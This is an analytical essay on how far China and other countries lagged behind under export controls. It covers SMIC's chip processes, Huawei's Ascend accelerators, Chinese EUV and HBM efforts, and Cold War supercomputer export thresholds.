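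The Defense Department was more sceptical about tuning. In comments printed with the GAO study, it argued that tuning a machine makes transistors smaller and faster, but that fitting many more of them into the same area requires the next generation of lithography equipment. If so, a factory that tunes its tools gets only part of the benefit of a new generation, and feature size alone exaggerates its progress. Chinese engineers would later push older tools much further to reach 7 nm.

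### Could make, or did make?

The Defense Department also disputed the main finding. It cited a November 2001 SMIC press release that put the company at 0.25 micron rather than 0.18, which would put China 2.0 generations behind instead of 1.0. The department added that SMIC, Grace and Motorola had "no production of note" in China in 2001. GAO replied that its staff had met SMIC's senior managers in June 2001 and later confirmed the information with them.

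This reply supports the claim that SMIC had the equipment for 0.18 micron, but not that it was making such chips in quantity. GAO's list gives only planned output for the three most advanced factories, none of which was yet at full capacity. Together they were to process 94,000 wafers a month, about as many as the other five combined. If the three are excluded, the finest process on the list is 0.3 micron and the gap is 2.5 generations, or roughly four to five years at GAO's rate of three to four years for two generations.

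The Defense Department preferred an estimate of six to eight years from RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US military. GAO objected that RAND had relied on secondary sources and industry data from 1997, and RAND's author confirmed that his information was at least three years old. By GAO's figures, China was 3.5 generations, or about five to seven years, behind in 1997, so the two studies differ mainly on how much had changed since then.

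The American benchmark is also uncertain. GAO, like the industry, used 0.13 micron as the state of the art in 2001, but an expert at the Naval Research Laboratory put worldwide commercial production at 0.18 microns. By that measure, SMIC's equipment had already caught up. Estimates of the gap in 2001 therefore range from zero to 2.5 generations, depending mainly on whether one counts equipment or output.

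Since replication lag depends on volume production, the higher estimates are more accurate. Chinese customers had little use for the newest process anyway. Only about 13 per cent of their demand was for chips between 0.18 and 0.5 micron, and the rest was for chips of 0.6 to 6 microns.

### The two-generations practice

US officials had been trying to slow China down, though they would not agree that this was their policy. In March 2001 the Commerce Department's under secretary for export administration told GAO that the government used licensing to keep China at least two generations behind the commercial state of the art. A director at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Defense Department, said the same. No document set out the practice. Under the regulations, which did not mention generations, officials were supposed to approve most applications from China, but to review at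 length or refuse items that would contribute directly and significantly to certain military missions, such as anti-submarine warfare.

When GAO sent out a draft of its study, the Departments of Commerce, Defense and State all objected that no such policy existed. They said officials judged each application separately under the published regulations, and Commerce said none of its policy-level officials had told GAO otherwise.

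GAO changed its text to distinguish the written policy from the practice, but did not withdraw the finding. The under secretary was a policy-level official, and he had confirmed his account in January 2002 after leaving office. Commerce had also undercut its own denial by acknowledging in its letter that it limited "certain exports" of chipmaking equipment to two generations behind the state of the art, while approving better equipment for some American-owned factories in China. Industry representatives knew of the practice too. The president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members wanted fewer controls, testified that the practice was hampering American suppliers without achieving its aim.

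Whether the practice failed depends on the same dispute over whether SMIC was producing chips at 0.18 or 0.25 micron. Production at 0.18 micron would have put China a generation closer to the state of the art than U.S. officials wanted, while 0.25 micron would have matched the gap they were aiming for. The Motorola factory in Tianjin is consistent with the 0.25 micron figure, because the United States had licensed it for that process when the state of the art was 0.13 micron.

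GAO criticized the lack of any analysis for choosing the right margin, and did not defend two generations as the answer. Since 1987, the government had not completed a study of whether China could buy equivalent tools elsewhere, nor had it assessed the combined effect of all the equipment exports it had allowed. GAO recommended both kinds of assessment, and its record shows that it closed all its recommendations as "not implemented" after Commerce replied in 2006. But two years later, GAO accepted that Commerce was using information about foreign suppliers when it decided what to control.

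A limit set at a number of generations behind the United States also shifts as American technology improves. Two generations behind is 0.25 micron when measured from 0.13, but about 0.09 when measured from the American level of 2007. Officials who follow such a limit have to keep approving better tools, even if the older ones were already good enough for the uses that worry them.

### Better chips and better weapons

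By 2002 the newest factories in China could print finer features than some American weapons required. The F-22 fighter, then in preproduction testing, relied on an Intel processor with 0.8-micron features, 4.5 generations behind the 0.18-micron features those factories could print. A military customer could also have placed a small order, since chipmakers in Taiwan and China told GAO that they would process as few as 3 to 25 wafers for a single buyer.

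But GAO's defence experts cautioned that having the components does not guarantee a working weapon. China had often struggled to turn designs into reliable systems. Its defence industry lacked basic skills, such as making the parts of a complex system work together, and its branches found it hard to collaborate, so for many weapons chips were probably not what held China back.

The three departments said that GAO had no evidence of any benefit to the Chinese military. The deputy under secretary of defense who signed her department's comments testified on the same day that an advanced chip industry would support China's military modernisation, for instance in radar. Her testimony concerned likely future benefits, so it doesn't contradict the departments' statement about the evidence so far. That lack of evidence is not very reassuring, however, because no one had inspected the equipment. GAO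 did not identify any Chinese weapon that used chips from the new factories, so its study gives a replication lag but no contribution lag.

### SMIC from 0.13 micron to 14 nanometres

After 2002 China stopped gaining on the leaders but kept pace with them. According to GAO's update, the most advanced company in China could make 65 nm chips in July 2008, when American companies were producing at 45 nm. GAO put this gap at one generation, or one to two years. But only about 7 per cent of the chips made in China were within a generation of the state of the art, and most were four to seven generations old.

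The United States had meanwhile relaxed some of its controls. Under a programme that began in June 2007, approved Chinese factories could receive controlled tools without a separate licence for each shipment. Three companies qualified to receive chipmaking equipment this way, but a year later only one had done so. Chinese toolmakers had also begun to build some advanced equipment, though they could not yet equip a whole factory.

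The replication lag for each node is the difference between the years in which each country first appears at that size. Down to 65 nm, the table below uses GAO's figures for the United States and China. For the last two nodes, it compares SMIC with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that became the world's leading contract chipmaker. The SMIC and TSMC dates are the years usually given for the start of volume production, and could be off by a year.

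| Node | Leader | China | Replication lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 micron | 1994 or 1995 | 1999 | 4–5 years |
| 0.18 micron | 1999 | 2001 or 2002 | 2–3 years |
| 0.13 micron | 2001 or 2002 | 2003 | 1–2 years |
| 90 nm | 2003 | 2005 | 2 years |
| 65 nm | 2005 | 2007 | 2 years |
| 28 nm | 2011 (TSMC) | 2015 (SMIC) | 4 years |
| 14 nm (TSMC's 16 nm) | 2015 (TSMC) | 2019 (SMIC) | 4 years |

The lag fell to about two years, then rose to about four and stayed there. Some of the rise is probably an artefact, because GAO recorded what factories could make, while the last two rows refer to volume production, which comes later. The earlier figures are also imprecise because GAO's readings are about two years apart. Changing the leader from the United States to TSMC makes the rise look smaller, since TSMC generally reached the earlier nodes a little after Intel, the source of some of GAO's American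 figures.

Counting generations gives a similar answer. Modern node names are only labels, so the formula no longer works, but the named steps can still be counted. In 2007 China was one step behind the United States. When SMIC started 28 nm production in 2015, TSMC had moved past 20 nm and was starting 16 nm, so SMIC was two steps behind. SMIC was still two steps behind when it started 14 nm production in late 2019, because TSMC had moved past 10 nm and had been producing at 7 nm since 2018. TSMC took four steps in the seven years from 28 nm to 7 nm, slightly faster than the two years per step in GAO's American data. SMIC matched this pace after 2015 but did not narrow the gap.

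SMIC fell further behind even while Chinese factories could buy a great deal of foreign equipment. The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy before 2018 let companies throughout the chip supply chain sell a range of products and services in China. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China grew from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021. This suggests the newer processes had become harder to master, and that buying the tools no longer brought a factory as close to the frontier as it had in the 1990s.

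Controls may still have played a part. Officials in 2001 said they were aiming for a gap of two steps, and the White House described a similar approach as US practice until 2022. To separate the two explanations, one would need to know which tools SMIC tried and failed to buy, which the trade totals don't show. GAO's studies can't settle the question either. In 2002 GAO concluded that controls had not effectively slowed China's purchases of advanced equipment, but it declined to speculate about what would have happened without them.

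## How far have older tools carried Chinese chipmaking since 2019?

When SMIC began making 14 nm chips in 2019, the leading chipmakers were starting to use EUV lithography, but SMIC could not buy the machines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. Jacobs recounts in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* that Washington began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to keep them out of China.

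SMIC could still buy immersion DUV machines, the best of the previous generation, and by 2022 it was using them to make 7 nm-class chips. The US government had not expected a Chinese company to manage this without EUV, according to Xataka's *SMIC ya tiene lista la tecnología de fabricación de chips más avanzada*. This is the clearest modern case of a company using permitted older tools to achieve what the controls aimed to prevent.

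### Printing fine lines with DUV

An immersion machine holds a film of water between its lens and the wafer, which lets it focus light more tightly. Even so, there is a limit to how closely it can print parallel lines in one exposure. Engineers call the distance from one line to the next the pitch:

minimum pitch = 2 × k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens focuses, and the best immersion machines reach 1.35. The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25. DUV light has a wavelength of 193 nm, so the limit is 2 × 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 71 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, which gives a limit of about 20 nm at the usual aperture of 0.33.

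STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone processor for the research firm SemiAnalysis and found that the tightest wiring on SMIC's newest process has a pitch of 32.5 nm (*Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*). DUV lithography can reach only about 36 nm by splitting the pattern in two, so SMIC has to split it in four.

The method is called self-aligned quadruple patterning. The machine first prints lines at four times the final pitch. Engineers coat the sides of each line with a thin film and remove the original line, which leaves two thinner lines. Repeating this turns the two into four. Huxiu's *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of SemiAnalysis's Kirin 9030 teardown, gives an example from SMIC's transistors, in which a mask with a 128 nm pitch produces silicon fins about 32 nm apart. The machine then needs further exposures to cut the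 lines wherever the circuit has a gap.

All this takes time and factory capacity. Cnews.cz's *Čínská čipová technologie sílí* estimates that quadruple exposure makes the affected step take at least four times as long per wafer. That is right if the machine exposes the layer four times, but the self-aligned method replaces most of those exposures with extra coating and etching. Multiple patterning also leaves less room for error. In the teardown images, the walls of SMIC's finest wiring trenches slant, and the lining piles up at the bottom.

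Before SMIC, TSMC used DUV for its own first 7 nm process in 2018, and Intel used quadruple patterning for a 36 nm pitch on its 10 nm process, which reached volume production years late. Chipmakers could therefore reach 7 nm without EUV. Withholding EUV mattered more for later nodes, where TSMC switched to EUV and SMIC had to keep adding DUV steps.

### SMIC's lag behind TSMC

SMIC calls its newer processes N+1, N+2 and N+3, and outsiders have to work out which chip generation each one matches. SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that SMIC was shipping 7 nm chips made on N+1. The first known example was a small bitcoin-mining chip. In September 2023 Huawei was selling a phone with a much more complex processor, the Kirin 9000S, made on N+2. N+3 followed in late 2025 with the Kirin 9030, used in Huawei's Mate 80 phones.

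SMIC's N+3 process fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses EUV for some layers. N+3 is 38 per cent less dense than Intel's newest process, 18A, according to James (2026), in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*. Some headlines claimed that SMIC had overtaken Intel because N+3 has a metal pitch of 32.5 nm, compared with 36 nm for 18A, but Intel had deliberately widened its pitch after moving the power wiring to the back of the chip.

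TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, based on another company's teardown, concludes that SMIC's N+3 process is "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. According to 3DTested, Huawei had a 5 nm chip in 2020, the Kirin 9000, which TSMC made.

The table gives the resulting lags, using the years usually given for TSMC's volume production.

| Level | TSMC volume production | SMIC's first known chip | SMIC volume production | Lag to first chip | Replication lag |
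|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2022 | 2023 | 4 years | 5 years |
| Density of TSMC's N6 | 2020 | 2025 | 2025 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 5 nm | 2020 | None by December 2026 | None by December 2026 | More than 6 years | More than 6 years |

SMIC's replication lag was about four years at 28 nm and 14 nm, and has grown since. SMIC was two generations behind TSMC when it reached 14 nm, and still two behind in 2023, when TSMC was making 3 nm chips. SMIC fell three generations behind when TSMC began 2 nm production in late 2025.

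The contribution lag is harder to measure, because SMIC does not publish when it bought each machine. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reports that SMIC developed its 7 nm-class processes with equipment it had bought before 2022, plus some Chinese tools. A 28 nm factory needs immersion machines, so SMIC must have had some by 2015. If 7 nm counts as near the frontier, the contribution lag was about seven years or a little more. SMIC spent most of that time mastering 28 nm and 14 nm, and shipped a 7 nm chip only about three years after it had 14 nm.

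Density also makes the process look better than it is. Huxiu reports that the Kirin 9030's largest core does about as much integer work per clock cycle as a phone core design from 2021. Apple's small, low-power core is 20 per cent faster and uses 1 watt, while Huawei's uses 4.5. Some of that difference comes from Huawei's design rather than SMIC's process. The graphics unit did better, with a 70 per cent gain over its predecessor, though a leading rival is still 2.4 times as fast. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, also describes progress in density but a significant gap in efficiency. A phone maker can tolerate the extra power use, but in a large data centre it becomes a major cost.

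### Does 7 nm pay?

A process reaches an economic yield when enough of its chips work to make it profitable at competitive prices. No one outside SMIC can say whether its 7 nm processes have reached that yield. MForum.ru's *Китай нарастит производство передовых чипов в 5 раз за 2 года?* (2026) reports a rumour that only 30 per cent of the 7 nm chips work. If 90 per cent of a competitor's chips worked and its wafers cost the same, each of SMIC's working chips would cost three times as much. SMIC's wafers probably also cost more to process because of the extra steps.

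SMIC's accounts look healthy. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* gives a gross margin of 25.3 per cent for the second quarter of 2026, with factories running at 93.7 per cent of capacity. But these figures cover the whole company, which mostly makes older chips. MForum.ru, citing Nikkei, puts China's entire capacity at 7 nm and "5 nm" at about 20,000 wafers a month. Even if SMIC had all of it, that would be less than 5 per cent of the wafers it shipped that quarter, after adjusting for wafer size. SMIC's co-chief executive said the surge in demand came mostly from chips other than CPUs and GPUs.

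SMIC can sell 7 nm chips that would be too expensive elsewhere, because US controls keep China's AI chip designers from using TSMC and SMIC is the only Chinese company mass-producing logic chips at this level. A 7 nm process can so matter to China long before it would be competitive in an open market. SMIC's low yield still limits output, because every failed chip uses up scarce factory capacity.

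### Chinese EUV machines

China needs its own EUV machines to match TSMC at 5 nm and below without adding ever more DUV steps. Jacobs, relaying a Reuters investigation, writes that a team in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025. The team includes former ASML engineers and used parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand. The prototype generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wants a working chip by 2028, while people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

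ASML's chief executive had said earlier in 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to reach this stage. The prototype makes him look too confident, but besides generating the light, an EUV machine needs extremely precise mirrors, which the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. A Chinese institute has passed EUV light through its own optical system, but it is still well behind Zeiss in accuracy.

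Two Chinese startups are developing EUV light sources. Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt source in autumn 2026 and expects to take another three to five years to bring its technology to market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML's demonstration machines had sources of about 10 watts in 2007, but Langdao's figure is probably inflated by comparison, because the company seems to measure power before the mirrors collect the light. EUVIC Optics also has an engineering prototype, which it raised about $7 million to develop, according to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). Its chief executive says chipmakers could already use the prototype to inspect chips for defects and test light-sensitive coatings, both easier than mass production.

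ASML's customers took about twelve years to get from those 10-watt sources to volume production with EUV in 2019. Chinese engineers may be quicker, since they know the approach works and some have built such machines before. If they make working chips between 2028 and 2030, they will be 9 to 11 years behind TSMC's first volume use of EUV, and their volume production will come later.

### High-bandwidth memory

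An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), where China started later. China's largest memory maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), has about a tenth of the world market for ordinary memory chips by revenue. HBM is harder to make, because the maker has to stack several memory chips, connect them vertically and discard the stack if something goes wrong.

The industry has moved from HBM3 to HBM3E and then HBM4. SK Hynix of South Korea, the market leader, began volume production of HBM3 in 2022 and HBM3E in 2024. CXMT started developing HBM3E as early as 2024. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that the company was making small quantities. Two months later, a Reuters report in The Standard, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, said CXMT would start limited production by the end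 of the year. Both accounts can be true if the earlier output was a trial run, as Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes it. Mass production could follow in 2027.

That would give a replication lag of about three years, but CXMT's product may not match the generation it is named for. One person told Reuters that in tests it performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. Measured against HBM3, the lag would be about five years, the same as SMIC's at 7 nm. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron are now making HBM4.

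CXMT's yield on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is 20 to 30 per cent, against around 70 per cent at SK Hynix, so it has to make roughly 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips to get the same number of usable ones. CXMT plans to produce HBM anyway, which shows how badly its customers need it. Because of the US controls, some Chinese buyers get HBM through unofficial channels, sometimes at several times the normal price.

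Huawei also says it has its own HBM. *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026) describes a design that Huawei will present at a conference in 2027, with a 4,096-bit connection, twice as wide as HBM4's. Huawei bonds whole wafers together instead of drilling connections through the stack. The bonding requires very precise alignment, which could lower the yield and raise the cost. So far the design is known only from a conference programme, which gives no evidence of volume production.

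### Logic, memory or packaging?

An accelerator needs a processor, enough memory and a package that joins them, so the scarcest of the three limits Chinese companies' output. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (July 2026) argued that SMIC's limited capacity was holding China back more immediately than any weakness in chip design. Their comparison did not include memory.

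By October the evidence suggested that memory was limiting production. Reuters' sources said that Chinese AI chipmakers had struggled to get enough advanced memory to increase output. Huawei and three Chinese competitors had just raised their prices by 20 to 50 per cent, as memory costs complicated their plans to make more chips. The memory in Huawei's Ascend 950PR also moves only 1.6 terabytes a second, a third of the H200's speed. Huawei sells the chip for work that needs less bandwidth, such as reading a user's prompt before the model answers. Such a chip would make sense even without a memory shortage, but it also saves the fastest memory for other chips.

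Memory is therefore probably the tightest limit at the end of 2026, with logic close behind. If CXMT solved its yield problems, SMIC's 7 nm capacity would soon become the limit again. There is less sign of a shortage of packaging for finished accelerators, although HBM is scarce partly because stacking memory is also a difficult packaging job.

### Huawei's Ascend chips and the H200

China hopes to replace Nvidia's chips mainly with Huawei's Ascend accelerators, and the research organisation Epoch AI treats Huawei as a useful proxy for China's progress. Huawei's best chip in December 2025 was the Ascend 910C. Nvidia's H200 had about 32 per cent more processing power and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). IFP, a US think tank that warned against large sales of the H200, said the practical gap was wider because Huawei's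 software often malfunctions and is hard to fix, especially in large clusters.

Huawei had published a roadmap three months earlier in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech by one of its rotating chairmen. The original dates below come from TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025), and the speeds from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. A chip's TPP is its 8-bit speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by 8, and a petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations a second.

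| Chip | Date in 2025 roadmap | Latest date | 8-bit speed (petaflops) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | – | 1 | 8,000 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | End of 2026 or early 2027 | 1 | 8,000 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 960 | Late 2027 | Early 2027 (training version) | 2 | 16,000 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | – | 4 | 32,000 | 14.4 |
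| *Nvidia H200, for comparison* | – | *Released 2024* | 2 | 16,000 | 4.8 |

Huawei's 910C has a TPP of about 12,000 in IFP's comparison. Its newer Ascend 950 has a lower TPP, which puts it further from the H200 in raw processing power. But unlike the 910C and the H200, the 950 supports 4-bit arithmetic, which can make trained models run faster.

IFP expected no Chinese chip to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has since moved the training version of the Ascend 960, the 960DT, forward by three quarters. In December 2026, *Huawei становится китайской Nvidia* (2026) still gave the first quarter of 2027 for the chip. If Huawei keeps to this date, it will match the H200 about three years after Nvidia released it. The lag in processing power is closer to five years, because the H200 uses the same processor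 as the 2022 H100 and differs mainly in its memory.

However, volume production can start later than the launch date. According to World Journal's *華為： AI晶片供需平衡 恐要等到2029年*, Huawei expects to start mass production of the 950DT only around the end of 2026 or early 2027. The company seems unlikely to produce the chip's successor in large numbers within a few months. Chinese developers also haven't switched to Huawei's chips for their hardest work. DeepSeek, for example, runs its models on Ascend chips but still trains large ones on Nvidia's.

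Nvidia's newer chips are also much faster. The B200 does 4.5 petaflops at 8 bits, more than twice as much as the 960DT. Huawei plans to reach 7.2 petaflops in 2029 with the Ascend 980, still only about 41 per cent of the 17.5 listed for Nvidia's Rubin. The Ascend 980 is planned to have faster memory than Rubin, but that depends on Huawei making very advanced HBM in quantity.

### How much does China produce?

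IFP estimated that China would produce 1–4 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2025, and 1–2 per cent in 2026. The US total includes the American-designed chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. The estimated share fell even though Chinese production was growing quickly. IFP cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would make 2.75 times as many Ascend processors in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first.

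Other estimates are somewhat higher. IFP also calculated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would obtain 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026, which puts China at 2–5 per cent of the US amount. This estimate is probably higher because some American chips go to other countries, so the United States obtains less than its companies produce. Del Sozzo and colleagues cited 5.3 per cent for 2025, but that figure compares capacity rather than output, and only for Huawei and Nvidia.

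Newer information bears on these estimates only indirectly. Huawei says that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* points out that the claim comes without sales figures or outside verification. Even if the claim is true, it is weak evidence of China's share of total output, because the American and Chinese governments have both restricted Nvidia's sales in China. Huawei also admits that it cannot meet Chinese demand, and its chairman expects the shortage to last until 2029 or later. The late start of the 950DT and CXMT's poor yields suggest that Chinese output in 2026 stayed at a low single-digit percentage of American output.

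### The case that the gap is closing faster

Some observers cited in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, think these lags understate China's progress. They call the shift to Chinese chips irreversible whether or not Washington relaxes its controls, and expect much larger breakthroughs within three years as Chinese suppliers of tools, materials and packaging improve together. State media have an obvious interest in promoting that forecast, but better evidence supports parts of it.

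SMIC keeps getting more out of its DUV machines. Huxiu describes a possible N+4 process with about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly the level of TSMC's first 5 nm process. It would need quadruple patterning on more layers and would be much harder than N+3. SMIC took about two years to get from N+2 to N+3. If it took another two to reach N+4, it would match TSMC's 5 nm in 2027, seven years after TSMC. At this pace, SMIC would fall further behind, because each new process is a smaller advance than TSMC's.

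Huawei hopes to avoid this problem by stacking layers of logic, which it calls LogicFolding. Its 2026 phone processor, the Kirin 9050, already uses this method. The company aims for 295 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* compares that density to TSMC's planned 1.4 nm-class process, A14. But Huawei counts the transistors in all the layers and divides by the area of the package. By that measure, the most advanced stacked chips elsewhere have already passed its target. Stacking also uses more silicon for each finished chip, a drawback for a company short of 7 nm capacity.

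More factories could matter more than a better process. According to MForum.ru's account of the Nikkei report, China wants to raise its capacity at 7 nm and "5 nm" from 20,000 wafers a month to 100,000 within one or two years, and to 500,000 by 2030. Huxiu reports that Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, has licensed N+2 and N+3, so SMIC may not remain the only producer. Chinese customers also plan to buy more local chips. In a Bloomberg Intelligence survey from June 2026, executives planned to spend 46 per cent of their accelerator budgets on them over the following year, up from 30 per cent.

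The effect on China's share depends on how fast American output grows in the meantime. If American output doubles every year and China takes two years to raise its own output fivefold, China's share grows by only a quarter, from 1–2 per cent to about 1.3–2.5 per cent. If China takes one year, its share rises to 2.5–5 per cent. Either way, the supply of memory would also have to grow fivefold.

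## Did controls on supercomputers delay the countries refused them?

A country that cannot get the fastest processors can still connect many slower ones. Soviet engineers built multiprocessor computers from the early 1960s, partly because their factories could not make individual processors as fast as Western ones, and engineers in China and India later did the same. This makes supercomputers, the fastest scientific computers of their day, the closest historical precedent for today's clusters of AI chips.

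The United States controlled supercomputers more strictly than other computers. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) calls the Cold War controls effective "beyond reasonable expectations" because there were few cases of a hostile country secretly acquiring and using a Western machine. This is good evidence that the machines stayed out of those countries, but it does not show how much longer the countries took to do the work they wanted the machines for.

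### A threshold that kept rising

In 1984 the United States and Japan, which made nearly all supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their exports. They controlled a list of about ten machines and added any new one that could do more than 100 million floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts) a second. In 1991 they replaced the list with a threshold of 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Buyers in many countries could get a faster machine only with safeguards, such as round-the-clock surveillance, software that audited its use, and limits on who had access to it.

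The table shows the threshold for civilian buyers in countries such as China, India and Russia, where US officials saw a risk that computers would end up in weapons programmes. Its sources are Goodman and colleagues, GAO, and McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006). Some changes took effect months after the dates given.

| Date | Threshold (MTOPS) | Reason |
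|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | First threshold agreed with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Workstations were passing the old limit; Washington wanted 2,000, but Japan objected |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Goodman and colleagues expected computers at this level to become uncontrollable |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Faster commercial processors |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Faster commercial processors |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS due in early 2001 |
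| January 2001 | 85,000 | President Clinton no longer thought the measure meaningful, but the law required a threshold |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Intel's Itanium chip, which would put a 32-processor server at this level |

The supercomputer threshold rose more than 970-fold in under eleven years, doubling about every thirteen months. Officials kept raising it mainly because ordinary computers kept reaching it. In the early 1990s, workstation makers found that their products legally counted as supercomputers. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the 1991 threshold.

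The controls could therefore keep computers of any particular speed from a country for only a few years. A Chinese company that needed a licence to buy a 10,000-MTOPS computer in 1996 could buy one without a licence by 2000. American laboratories had much faster machines by then, so the controls could preserve a relative lead for longer than they could prevent any particular calculation.

Some computers also reached buyers whom the rules were meant to exclude. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe a computer from the American company Sun that ended up at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha after a Hong Kong distributor reportedly sold it without a licence. It was returned to the United States in November 1997. Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers for its nuclear weapons laboratory at Arzamas-16 after the United States had refused to approve such sales. Russia moved them to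 a commercial computing centre in the same town after two years of negotiation. The United States could sometimes undo an illegal sale, but computers improved so quickly that the buyer might already have had most of the benefit.

### Where a threshold can work

Goodman and colleagues tried to give the choice of threshold a firmer basis, arguing that controls on supercomputers make sense only if three conditions hold: some important military problems require a very fast computer, some rival has the skill to work on those problems, and the computers can be kept from that rival. The first condition sets an upper limit on the threshold, and the third sets a lower limit.

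The lower limit for an export-control threshold is the speed of the best computer that rivals can get anyway, by building it or by buying one that nobody can track. The upper limit depends on the applications, each of which has a minimum speed below which the answer arrives too late or is too crude to use. A codebreaker who needs a key within 24 hours, for example, gains little from a computer that takes a month. Officials should set the threshold just below the minimum speed for the least demanding application that rivals can't already run. If rivals can get computers fast enough for every application that matters, no useful threshold is left.

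To estimate the lower limit, Goodman and colleagues looked at how hard each commercial model was to supervise. Small machines sold through dealers were harder to track than large ones that needed liquid cooling and visits from the maker's engineers. Makers' estimates of how many machines they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Multiprocessor workstations were the hardest to supervise because an owner could buy a slow version and add processors later. Silicon Graphics sold one for $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with 18, and a customer could upgrade such a machine without telling the company.

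The authors assumed that a model could no longer be controlled two years after it first shipped, by which time a second-hand market had developed. On that basis, they put the lower limit at 4,000–5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and predicted that it would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

The study based the upper limit on the ratings of the smallest computers that people running military applications said they could manage with. It also used a Defense Department survey of about 700 applications. One group of applications, which included radar processing and the design of acoustic sensors, began at about 7,000 MTOPS. Another, which included military weather forecasting, began at about 10,000. The useful range in 1995 therefore ran from about 4,200 to 7,000 MTOPS. The study forecast that the first group would be beyond control in 1997 and most of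 the second by 2000, but that new and more demanding applications would appear.

Nuclear weapons and codebreaking were the traditional reasons for the controls, but the study found that computers below the threshold could already do essentially all the basic work in both fields. The most advanced nuclear simulations still needed more powerful computers, but these simulations mostly helped countries that already had nuclear weapons make them safer or do without live tests.

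The government followed the study fairly closely. In 1996 it set the threshold at 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, the bottom of the first group of applications, and at 2,000 for military buyers. GAO called the study a key element in that decision but criticised its evidence. In 1998 GAO testified that countries such as China and Russia could not get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. This suggests that a determined government could have kept the threshold lower for a while, at a cost to its own companies. But it does not refute Goodman and colleagues, whose main concern was American machines that owners could upgrade or resell.

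A more serious weakness is that the upper limit reflects what American engineers said they needed. Goodman and colleagues acknowledged that scientists with poor computers may devise methods that need less computing. They also had little information on which rivals could run which applications, and in 2000 GAO noted that the US government still had not assessed this. The framework can therefore show when a control has become futile, but it is much less reliable for judging whether the control prevented anything important before then.

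The first study's forecasts held up fairly well. When the Commerce Department released a sequel, it noted that computers above 2,000 MTOPS had become widely available by 1997, as the first study had predicted. That was an easy test, because the study's forecast was 7,500 MTOPS. Its forecast of more than 16,000 MTOPS by the end of the decade is a better test, and in autumn 2000 a four-processor computer of about 24,000 MTOPS was about to reach the mass market.

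### Clusters of ordinary computers

The 1995 study based its lower limit on single machines, although buyers can also connect workstations into a cluster. The study considered most clusters impossible to control, because all the parts were on general sale and the software was free on the internet. It still did not base the limit on them, because a cluster often delivers far less computing power than its processors have in total.

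The difference lies in how much the processors need to communicate. In some problems, such as image analysis and ray tracing (computing a picture by following rays of light), each processor can work alone on its share of the data, and the user combines the answers at the end. In a weather model, each patch of air affects its neighbours, so the processors have to exchange results constantly. Workstation networks carried a tenth to a hundredth as much data as the connections inside an integrated parallel computer, with correspondingly longer delays. In the examples that Goodman and colleagues cite, clusters often sped up a single program well with 8 to 12 workstations, but few gained much from adding more. Clusters could not compete with integrated computers on weather prediction.

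Better networks could change this. The study cites a simulation of 256 IBM workstations calculating how pollution spreads over Los Angeles. The simulated cluster beat a 16-processor Cray, but only with a fast network, a parallel file system and much more efficient messaging software than usual. The study predicted that such improvements would make networks harder to distinguish from supercomputers, and urged the government to study clusters before they undermined the controls.

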